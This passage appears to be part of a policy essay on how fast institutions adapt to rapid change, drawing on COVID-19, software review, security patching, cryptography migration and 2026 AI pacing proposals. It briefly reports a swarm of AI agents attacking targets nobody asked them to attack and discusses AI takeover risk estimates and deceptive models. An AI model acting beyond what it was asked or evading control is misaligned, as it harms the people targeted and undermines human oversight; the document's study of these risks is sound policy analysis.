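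Preparation for the same task fits the results best. The vaccine companies had already practised most of what they needed to do. The CDC's emergency plans didn't cover making a test, and its experience with influenza kits was in another laboratory. The unemployment agencies had decades of experience with ordinary claims and almost none with the self-employed.

These few cases, like the five older American laws, support only a weak inference. They also all come from one country, and they became famous for going well or badly.

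The six vaccines in Operation Warp Speed provide a useful check because they all targeted the same virus, had public backing, and faced the same regulator and measure of success. The FDA authorised two in December 2020, Janssen's in February 2021 and Novavax's in July 2022. It never authorised the AstraZeneca or Sanofi vaccines. Without the two authorised in December 2020, the programme would look much less impressive, and none of the features in the table would be a good explanation.

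Workload may explain as much of the difference in speed as any of the factors above. Developing a vaccine is one large project, which companies can speed up by doing its parts at the same time. An unemployment office has to spend staff time on each claim, and its queue suddenly became almost thirty times as long. Vaccine companies ran into a similar limit only when they had to produce hundreds of millions of doses, and then they fell behind. Institutions may speed up a single urgent project quite well and still fail when faster change brings many more cases.

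### What writers on AI concluded

In her post *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, used the pandemic to question a common source of optimism about AI, the prospect of a "slow takeoff" in which AI transforms the world over years instead of suddenly. She adopted the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition, under which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one.

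Krakovna concluded from the pandemic that slow AI takeoff might not be much safer than fast takeoff unless institutions improved. Slow takeoff could let people learn from weaker AI systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a serious problem. She argued that the pandemic had offered the same three chances and that most institutions had wasted them. Governments learned lessons from SARS that didn't carry over well to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, but most didn't use it to stock up on protective equipment or prepare to test. As late as March 2020, people were still dismissing the virus as no worse than flu.

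One commenter thought she was too pessimistic, because most institutions had acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for COVID-19, but it would be fast enough if decisions about AI could take several years. The commenter conceded that AI might not produce an obvious crisis that pushes people to act quickly.

Whether two months is fast depends on the pace of change. If infections double every three days, two months allows twenty doublings, or about millionfold growth. Training compute growing fivefold a year increases by only about 31% in two months. But this comparison makes institutions look faster than they were, because the two months end in mid-March, when governments began to act, and many of their responses didn't work until much later. Over the fifteen months it took to offer every American adult a vaccine, training compute growing at the same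 rate would increase more than sevenfold.

The commenter also argued that the pandemic posed many new problems, such as a worldwide shortage of masks, whereas the underlying causes of unsafe AI would probably change little as systems improved. Others replied that governments had failed even at problems they knew about, and the commenter accepted this. The American cases mostly support that reply, since laboratories had long known how to prevent contamination, and the old computers in unemployment offices were a known problem before the pandemic.

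Another objection was that the pandemic resembled fast takeoff more than slow, because the virus appeared suddenly. Krakovna answered that many earlier epidemics and warnings had preceded it. She thought the response during 2020 was most relevant to a takeoff lasting months, while the lack of preparation before 2020 was more relevant to one lasting years. That distinction is sensible, but she wrote before any vaccine trial had succeeded, so her post covers the period when institutions were noticing and deciding, and misses the best example of compression.

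Krakovna later considered whether institutions had improved with practice. She thought governments had generally responded faster to the Omicron variant in late 2021 than to the original virus, which gave her some hope, at least for warnings that resemble earlier ones. But she noted that Britain had delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant to avoid cancelling Christmas. Britain and Canada introduced travel bans against Omicron when it was already spreading inside their borders, so some of the faster responses were still too late to do much good.

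The vaccines are a harder test of practice, because updating one should be much easier than inventing it. South African scientists reported Omicron in November 2021, and the FDA authorised boosters adapted to it on 31 August 2022. That took nine months, only two fewer than the original vaccine. The need was less urgent, since the original vaccine still protected well against severe illness. Most of the delay came before the end of June, when the FDA told manufacturers which version of Omicron to target, and it authorised the new boosters two months later.

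## Institutions now facing fast AI progress

AI improved so quickly in 2025 and 2026 that a few institutions have now experienced both slower and faster change, and figures exist for some of them at both speeds. These observations are early, mostly lack a comparison group, and cover months instead of decades. But they concern AI itself, while shop prices, hospital wards and bomber plants are only rough proxies for it.

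### Programmers and their reviewers

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are sets of proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at the company and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

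The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The announcement had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, kept rising, and had roughly doubled after nine months. The pull requests also got larger, so developers weren't splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

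Ten months is far less than the five to ten years Nardo expected full adjustment to take. But this company put no limit on its engineers' use of AI tools, and much of its code was recent. In codebases started before 2022, the gain was about 12% and may have been zero, compared with 44% in newer ones. He and colleagues regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

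Code review adapted much less. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with at least one human reviewer fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total also tripled, about nine times as many pull requests had no human review. AI review spread from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, and handled the extra load by approving roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers therefore seem to have a limited capacity for careful review, and the company kept its speed by approving more work without it.

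The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But developers mostly reverse mistakes that somebody notices soon, so this measure leaves out code that works today but that nobody will understand well enough to repair in three years. The next bottleneck at this company is probably how well people understand their own product.

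The evidence from public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for changes that did was typically about eight percentage points lower. The difference disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. People reviewed less than 30% of changes from contributors the study calls fleet operators. In early 2024, before these contributors had AI agents, the figure was about 50%, which was already lower than for other contributors.

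Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how AI tools affected both the writing of code and the release of finished software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. With all three generations of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers made 180% more commits, which are saved batches of changes. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

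The economists explain this by weak links. Each stage after writing code still needs human effort, and they estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for it, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. As an illustration, suppose finished software depends equally on code, X, and human effort, H, and both start at 1. Output is then

(½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises output by only 26%, because the same people still have to review, test and release the code.

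There may be another bottleneck after release. In four large app stores, the number of new apps generally rose from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not. Either the extra apps were poor or users had not yet found them, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. The pace of change may therefore be much closer to 30% than to 180% for an institution that deals with finished products, while one that has to check the code itself faces the 180%.

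The two studies suggest different reasons why the gains grow over time. In the company study, He and colleagues found that output rose with a developer's accumulated use of AI, which suggests that people need months to learn. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Claude Code, an AI coding agent, within three weeks of its release. Their gains leveled off and then jumped when Anthropic released a better model, which suggests that the tool improved more than its users did. The company study can't rule this out, because new models arrived as developers were using AI more heavily. Each new kind of tool may bring another nine-month lag if learning causes the gains, but most of that lag could disappear if better models cause them.

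### Finding flaws and fixing them

Software security has longer records. When someone finds a flaw in a piece of software, its maker writes a patch to fix it, which every organisation using the software then has to install. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026), a personal web page, combines figures from two security companies, Mandiant and Edgescan. In 2018–19, attackers typically first used a flaw 63 days after a patch became available. By 2023 this had fallen to five days, and in 2025 the first attack typically came an estimated seven days before the patch. Over the same years, organisations kept taking between 48 and 76 days to repair serious flaws in web applications.

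The time available for repairs shrank by 70 days but repairs got no faster, which is roughly what we would expect if organisations responded with a fixed lag. The two series cover different flaws, because the series on available time includes only those that attackers used. Most of the decline came before AI could do much of this work, so it is better evidence of how organisations respond to pressure in general than of how they respond to AI.

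Other figures are worse. SecurityWeek cites a report by the telecoms company Verizon in which the median time to fix a flaw that attackers were known to be using rose from 32 days to 43. According to Zafran, a security vendor, the share of such flaws that organisations fixed completely fell from 38% to 26%. The 43-day median presumably covers only completed repairs, so the true lag is longer. These figures are for 2025, so they serve as a baseline for the faster AI progress of 2026.

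The number of newly disclosed flaws is growing too. The Hacker News (2026) reports 48,185 in 2025, 22% more than the year before, and cites a projection of 66,000 for 2026. SecurityWeek reports a forecast of about 59,000.

In spring 2026 a new Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, proved extremely good at finding software flaws, and Anthropic used it in Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026) reports that in its first month the model found more than 10,000 serious flaws, fewer than 1% of which had patches by then. This isn't good evidence of overload, because if repairs still took 48 days or more, almost none would be ready within a month even if finding the flaws took no time. The share fixed after six months would be much more informative.

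The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) shows a clearer sign of overload. It runs the main American database of known security flaws and adds details that help organisations decide what to fix first. According to Patch Day Alert's *The patch window went negative. Now what?*, on 15 April 2026 NIST took about 29,000 backlogged entries off its schedule and said it would add details to only 15% to 20% of new ones, or about 9,000 to 12,000 a year if there are 59,000 new flaws. NIST sensibly gave priority to flaws that attackers already use and to software that matters most to the government. But measuring its lag only on the entries it still processes may now show an improvement.

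SecurityWeek reports that Cisco, a maker of network equipment, has stopped assessing security flaws one at a time and now groups related flaws and publishes them twice a month. This saves effort per flaw, but a flaw found just after a release date may have to wait two weeks to be published.

### Moving to new cryptography

Post-quantum cryptography is a family of methods for encrypting and signing data that should withstand quantum computers, which could one day break today's methods. NIST asked for candidates in 2016 and finished its first standards in August 2024. A 2022 presidential memorandum aimed for federal agencies to switch by 2035, but an order that President Donald Trump signed on 22 June 2026 brought this forward for the most important systems, to the end of 2030 for agreeing on encryption keys and the end of 2031 for digital signatures (The Hacker News, 2026).

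That first acceleration probably had little to do with AI. *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026) attributes it to faster progress in quantum computing. The second came after researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and told the US government. On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the new standards. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that the companies' findings led to the NSA's call.

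Three days later the two companies issued a joint statement that set a new date for switching their own systems (Anthropic, 2026). The date had been "several years out" and is now the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. If they succeed, they will have switched less than three years after NIST finished the standards, compared with the more than ten years that the 2035 target allowed agencies.

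So far this is only a plan, and the federal dates are only deadlines. The Hacker News warned in June that the federal targets might slip once the hard work started. The agencies first have to find out which cryptography they use and where, and many don't know. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which eight large technology companies signed on the day of the NSA's call, supports moving "as soon as possible" and gives no date.

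Two AI companies are also a poor guide to everyone else. They have plenty of engineers and control most of their own software, whereas an agency or a power company may own equipment that nobody can update. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes the head of the UK's cyber security centre advising most users to take "a measured approach". Outsiders also can't calculate the full lag, because the companies have not revealed when they found the weaknesses.

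Like the COVID-19 vaccines, the quick switch depends on earlier work. NIST had spent eight years choosing standards to counter a different threat, and those standards happened to suit this one. Without them, the companies could not have set a date in 2027.

The new standards may not be permanent either. Otto reports that, in the same week, Anthropic published research that slightly weakened the mathematics behind two of them but did not yield a practical way to break either. An organisation that hurries to adopt a standard may have to replace it again, much as bomber plants had to retool for each new model. The NSA therefore valued the ability to swap methods as much as the strength of any single method. Building in that ability makes the present migration more expensive but should shorten the next one.

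### Overseeing the AI companies

Oversight of AI developers has moved at very different speeds. The table compares three measures, using one defensible start date for each.

| Measure | Start | End | Time | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Entry into force, August 2024 | 39 months | Binding, in stages |
| California's SB 53 | Introduction, January 2025 | Signature, September 2025 | Nearly 9 months | Binding |
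| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | First of a run of AI hacking incidents, July 2026 | Signature, September 2026 | About 2 months | None |

The EU's 39 months are an underestimate, because most of the Act's duties start later. The original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Lawmakers added these rules during the negotiations, and they took effect in August 2025. The main rules on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal. It has also postponed the rules for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. The delays came partly because the technical standards companies would follow weren't ready.

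American states acted faster but required less. California's law requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. It took nine months, or about 20 counting from the introduction of an earlier, stricter bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that New York and Illinois have also passed transparency laws.

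The federal government has relied mainly on agreements. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release (GigaLaw, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members. The accord creates no legal requirements, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

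The three measures took less time when fewer parties had to agree and those parties had less to give up. The same was roughly true of the older American responses to DNA research and cars. The accord took two months, but it is a set of promises, which is a much weaker form of oversight than a law. Averaging these lags, or using the shortest to forecast the others, would be a mistake.

### Left behind, or late to start?

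Amodei thinks governments have fallen behind AI. He writes that Congress can take several years to pass a law, and that AI could go from a toy to something like a country of geniuses in a data centre in that time. He welcomes policymakers' recent interest but judges their early actions "at least a year out of step" with AI. He wants the most powerful models to be independently tested before release and governments to have the power to block dangerous ones, as they do in aircraft safety.

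He also expects AI to overload regulators that have little to do with AI. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through American or European regulation. If AI greatly increases the number of promising drugs, he thinks they will overwhelm the agencies unless regulators accept faster kinds of evidence. He gives no figures for how many more applications the agencies could handle.

Events since then give his view some support. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports a joint warning from June that the timeline for such attacks was months, not years. Yet when AI companies and others published an open letter on cyber defence in August, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) noted that the signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines. The press reports described the September accord as another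 set of voluntary promises. Amodei runs one of the companies setting the pace, so he is partly responsible for the gap he describes.

The same events also fit a more hopeful account, in which governments and companies waited until the danger was visible and then acted. The testing agreements, the accord and the NSA's call all came within about eight months of Mythos Preview. Amodei thought detailed laws in 2023 and 2024 would probably have missed the most important risks, because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, so Anthropic supported transparency rules instead. On this account, part of the lag was a sensible choice to learn more first. The August letter was also hopeful. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), it described a "defenders' window" in which AI could help to fix weaknesses that had built up for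 years.

The hopeful account overstates the importance of the accord. Seven AI companies had already promised the White House in July 2023 that outsiders would test their models, and President Joe Biden signed a broad executive order on AI that October. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Some of what happened in 2026 was therefore a second attempt at work the government had begun in 2023, when the danger was much less visible.

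We also can't tell from an eight-month burst of activity which kind of response this is. All three of the simple rule-writing agencies sped up at first when the pace jumped, including the one that later fell hopelessly behind. Most of the 2026 measures are decisions and announcements, so nobody knows yet how long they will take to work. Better evidence should arrive fairly soon. The two AI companies are due to finish changing their cryptography by the end of June 2027, Verizon's next report should show whether organisations patched faster or slower during 2026, and the EU's postponed rules are due in December 2027.

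## What a pacing rule can take from past delays

To get a speed limit for AI out of past delays, one has to assume four things:

1. Historians measured the past lags correctly.
2. A lag has the same length whatever the pace of change.
3. Adapting to AI is much like the tasks in the record.
4. Institutions will have the same tools as before.

The fastest permissible pace is the tolerable gap divided by the lag. The 2023 proposal to limit training compute was based on this idea.

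The pace a rule permits can change severalfold depending on when you start counting the lag. The federal law on American aviation came 23 years after the Wright brothers' flight but eight years after regular airmail began. If institutions can tolerate a gap of 12 units, a 23-year lag permits a pace of 0.52 units a year and an eight-year lag permits 1.5. Even the lower limit may be too high, because the records leave out problems that nobody has solved yet.

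There is good evidence that lags do not stay the same length when change speeds up. Argentine shops changed their prices three to five times as often when inflation rose tenfold. In hospitals, the fullest wards became more dangerous. Calm years are a poor test of whether lags are constant, since those of Mexican shops appeared to be constant until inflation rose.

How well past delays predict future ones depends on which AI task is involved. Patching software is familiar work, though there is now more of it, so past patching times are a reasonable starting point. But no regulator has a record of how long it takes to decide whether a model is likely to attack computers that nobody asked it to attack. COVID-19 suggests that familiarity matters a lot, since American institutions did best at work they had already practised.

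The assumption about tools is already false for some firms. At the software company that doubled its output, AI came to review 84% of proposed code changes. Legislatures and courts may change their methods much more slowly.

### The same record, different speed limits

Even with perfect records, the limit depends on how the lag changes with the pace of invention. The hypothetical agencies described earlier each needed eight years to produce a rule when inventors introduced one new kind of machine a year. Suppose society can tolerate 12 kinds of machine without a rule.

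If the lag is fixed at eight years and r machines arrive each year, the gap is 8r, which reaches the limit of 12 when r is 1.5. The threshold agency waits until six machines have built up and then takes two years to respond, during which another 2r arrive. Its gap peaks at 6 + 2r, which reaches 12 when r is 3. The maximum pace is therefore twice as high for the threshold agency, even though its past record shows the same eight-year lag.

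| Response | Pace that keeps the gap within 12 | Gap at a pace of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lag | 1.5 | Settles at 24 |
| Threshold | 3 | Peaks at 12 |
| Capacity limit of two rules a year | 1.5 | Ends up growing by 1 a year |
| Output that falls when the backlog is large | 1.25 | Ends up growing by 3 a year |

A planner who wrongly assumes a fixed lag holds inventors to half the speed that would be safe. If the planner wrongly assumes a threshold instead, the gap reaches twice the tolerable size when the lag is fixed, and grows without end when the agency has reached its capacity limit. But assuming a fixed lag isn't always cautious. The agency whose output falls when its backlog is large can never write more than 1.33 rules a year, so a limit of 1.5 a year would eventually overwhelm it.

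If faster change shortened the agency's lag as much as it shortened the time prices in Argentina stayed unchanged, the limit would be about 2.4. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much a regulator's lag shortens as change speeds up.

A planner who confuses a fixed lag with a capacity limit might also discover the mistake quite late. Suppose the pace jumps from one machine a year to three. In both cases, the backlog passes 12 after 2.3 years. After ten years it is about 19 with the fixed lag and 20 with the capacity limit, although the first is levelling off and the second will grow indefinitely.

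### When slowing AI slows adaptation

If pressure shortens institutions' delays in adapting, easing it should lengthen them, so a rule that slows AI may also slow the institutions it was meant to help.

Suppose a technology becomes dangerous once it is 12 units beyond what the threshold agency can handle. If that gap grows by three units a year, the technology becomes dangerous in year 4. The agency starts work in year 2, when the gap reaches six, and finishes in year 4, just in time. Now suppose a pacing rule halves the pace from the start. The technology becomes dangerous in year 8, but the gap doesn't reach six until year 4, so the agency starts two years later and finishes in year 6. The rule delays the danger by four years but adds only two years of safety margin.

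In this example, half the delay is lost because the agency starts when the gap is halfway to a dangerous size. If it started a quarter of the way there, only a quarter would be lost. If it started only once the gap was dangerous, slowing the technology would add no margin.

Slowing the technology therefore helps after people have begun to respond. If the rule halves the pace in year 2, when the agency has just started, the danger arrives in year 6 and the agency still finishes in year 4. The full two-year delay is useful, provided that officials don't relax once the technology slows.

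Slower change can also delay the evidence people need. Pfizer's vaccine trial, for example, would have taken longer if there had been fewer infections. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI safety. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had very little to study in the extra time. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

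Slower change still leaves a smaller gap, which is the main reply to the reverse problem. When the pace falls from 3 to 1.5, the threshold agency's lag grows from four years to six, but its widest gap falls from 12 to 9. Argentine shops left prices unchanged for longer when inflation fell, but those prices were less wrong. None of the simple models gives a larger gap at a slower pace. There could be an exception if people under pressure learn methods that they keep, as they did in busy aircraft plants, but they would have to learn a lot to outweigh the effect of the slower pace.

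A smaller gap does not guarantee that anyone will close it. Amodei makes his proposal conditional on developers using the time they gain. He believes that spending an extra year or two aligning models with human intentions before they reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He has mostly AI researchers in mind, though he also wants more time for public deliberation.

An economic model suggests that how time is used before more advanced capabilities arrive may matter more than delaying them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower, without changing when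 capabilities arrive. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point.

The starting probabilities and the rate at which computing power produces safety are both assumptions. The result also applies poorly to a legislature, because more computing power wouldn't let it hold hearings faster. Institutions that need calendar time would benefit more from delay than Gan's safety researchers do.

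### What the 2026 proposals rest on

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Leicht describes pacing as choosing how fast AI develops, and slowing down if going faster would overwhelm institutions. He compares this to "flattening the curve", the attempt to spread out COVID-19 cases so that hospitals could cope. The comparison implies that institutions can handle only so much change at once. Leicht writes that nobody knows how pacing would work in practice, which suggests that its advocates have not estimated this limit.

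In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes their request for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. The request did not specify how fast that development should be.

Amodei took up the phrase in September and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

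In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements, including mandatory risk assessments and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Anthropic will itself wait 14 days. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

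The waiting period is meant to stop AI from accelerating out of control. Amodei likens it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Giving courts or regulators enough time to adapt is a different purpose, and the 60 to 90 days aren't based on any record of how long that takes.

AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed four options over the summer, which it suggested trying roughly in order:

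- A temporary pause on improving the most advanced models. A company might, for example, have to spend all its computing power on serving customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company publishes.
- A ban on using recent models for AI research. A company could use only models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.
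- A ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, which independent assessors would estimate.

The group recommended choosing either the minimum shares or the ban on recent models, but not both. It considered the risk ceiling the best option in principle but the hardest to carry out well.

The 1% figure comes from a rough calculation. The group supposed that getting from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at almost everything would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of an AI takeover. It thought regulation might reduce that chance to around 40%. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42%. But the rule is meant to slow AI down, and if it stretched the 18 months to 30, the same monthly ceiling would allow a total risk of about 60%. The ceiling would have to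 fall to roughly 0.6% to keep the total near 40%.

The group based its estimate of how much delay is available mostly on competition with China. It put the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimated that China would need around a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. American regulation alone could therefore allow a delay of about a year. This figure depends on how far China lags behind the United States, not on how long an institution takes to adapt.

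*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) comes closer than any other proposal to using an adaptation lag. It would require a company to test a new model for a minimum period before its own staff could use it for anything else. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because short tests can miss some problems, such as those that appear when many agents work together or when one works on a long task. The wait therefore depends on how long a particular technical task takes. Such durations are probably the safest to carry forward from the past, since they depend less on how hard people are trying.

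The longest delay is in another AI Futures Project plan, which would put off superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the aim is for the world to be ready when superintelligence arrives. The argument from lags has the same goal, but being ready here includes knowing how to control superintelligent AI, and no historical record can show how long it will take to learn that.

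None of these numbers seems to come from past institutional lags. Amodei complained in June about how slowly Congress acts, but he didn't estimate its speed. This makes the proposals less vulnerable to the problems with historical lags, but it also means nobody has shown that 14 days, 90 days or nine months would be enough for institutions to catch up.

A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's proposal used past delays to argue that pacing would come too late. The reader cited the time Congress spent on earlier financial laws and the 12 to 24 months an agency usually needs to write a rule, and concluded that an enforceable pacing rule would take four to six years. Another reader replied that Congress can pass emergency laws within days.

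Both had a point, since Congress has often acted quickly and left agencies to spend years on the details. A pacing law would probably take effect sooner if it left few details to settle. A law imposing a 60-day wait must define which models it covers, what work they may not do and when the 60 days start, whereas a monthly risk ceiling needs a whole profession of risk assessors.

### How much time a waiting period buys

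*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses AI Futures Project's model of how AI research would speed up to estimate how much a waiting period for new AI systems would delay superintelligence. A 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The total delay is longer than one wait because every new system has to go through it, but it is still modest because researchers keep using the previous system, which is only slightly worse.

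Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives similar figures. He expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The agreement adds less support than an independent estimate would, because Lifland works at AI Futures Project and also used its modelling. He calls his estimates highly uncertain. He assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which favours the proposal.

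Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by even less, only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Gould and Bostock point out that the proposal's 126 days fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. That also looks short compared with most institutional lags. Congress passed its four best-known emergency laws in under 126 days, counting from the events usually seen as their triggers, but California's AI law took nearly nine months. The average federal workplace safety standard took about twenty times as long as the 126 days.

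Stricter rules would gain more time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of computing power that companies use to improve capabilities. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the period of explosive AI progress by about a year. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

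### A fixed wait or one that adjusts

A pacing rule that sets a fixed number of days will be wrong if institutions adapt faster or slower than expected. The alternative is to measure how well they are coping and adjust the pace to match.

Suppose inventors want to release three machines a year but may not release another while 12 are waiting for rules. If the agency has a fixed lag or a capacity limit of two rules a year, the backlog rises to 12 and the inventors then slow to 1.5 machines a year. If the agency's output falls under a large backlog, they slow to 1.25, and the backlog never gets big enough to overwhelm it. If the agency has a threshold response, they can continue at three. In every case they end up at the pace in the table above, and nobody has to know which kind of agency it is.

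It is hard to find a measure that stays reliable once so much depends on it. An agency can shrink its backlog by approving things without reading them, much as busy programmers did with their colleagues' code, or by taking cases off its list, as happened with the American database of security flaws. An official who wanted to stop AI could do so by writing no rules. Error rates would reveal careless approvals, but often only years later.

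For AI, the most discussed measure is whether a company has completed a convincing safety assessment. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) quotes Amodei's suggestion to block models above certain capability levels "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) reports that Amodei is open to limits on computing power but prefers this approach because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology.

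*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues against relying on such assessments. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe. The assessments would therefore rest on loose judgements, and companies would press hard for favourable ones. Westover expects dangerous work to continue with official approval. He also compares the approach to driving close to a cliff before braking, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thought.

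A calendar rule avoids most of this, because nobody has to judge whether a model is safe. But AI Futures Project notes that auditors would still have to decide whether what a model is doing counts as AI research. Developers also keep adjusting a model and can argue about when they finished training it. Under the LessWrong proposal for minimum testing periods, the testing period starts when the developer sends an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the exact model. AI Futures Project adds that simple rules such as limits on computing power apply to every company equally, while a hostile government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked.

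Simple rules may also slow AI down at the wrong time. AI Futures Project notes that if companies must always hold back the same share of computing power, most of the extra time comes while AI is still fairly weak. The group would prefer that time later, when the risk is higher and AI could help more with safety research and governance. In the threshold example, it was also better to slow down later, once people had begun to respond.

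A sensible compromise would set a minimum wait and lengthen it when measurements show that institutions are falling behind. Regular review would matter too. In 1942 Kuznets asked for production goals to be reconsidered at least every quarter. AI Futures Project wants the government to adjust the shares of computing power as it measures AI capabilities. Those measurements would track the pace of the technology, but someone would still have to measure whether regulators and companies were keeping up.

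Anthropic's training delay is a small example of a minimum delay that can be extended. It lasts at least six weeks, and Amodei has promised to extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. He says the delay has helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. That is some evidence that Anthropic used the time, although the number doesn't show how many issues remain or how many it would have fixed anyway. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has done enough. Johnson reports that Amodei would like Congress to consider letting a federal centre decide when a pause is needed.

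### Institutions with AI tools

AI might also make institutions faster, in which case past lags would overestimate future ones. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine a century of progress arriving in a decade. They argue that some of the resulting problems could wait for superintelligent help, but that others would arise before it was available or have to be dealt with during a short window. They therefore want people to start using such help earlier and use it better.

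How much AI drafting would shorten a regulator's lag depends on the work AI can't do. If drafting and human judgement combine in that work as code and human effort do in Demirer and colleagues' estimates for software, unlimited free drafting would raise output by only 26%. An agency that could write two rules a year would then manage about 2.5. If three new machines a year each needed a rule, it would still fall further behind.

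AI can also increase the agency's workload. If it doubles the agency's capacity from two rules a year to four, but also doubles the number of new machines from three a year to six, the gap grows by two a year instead of one. An institution that is already falling behind therefore has to increase its capacity faster than its workload grows to stop the gap from growing.

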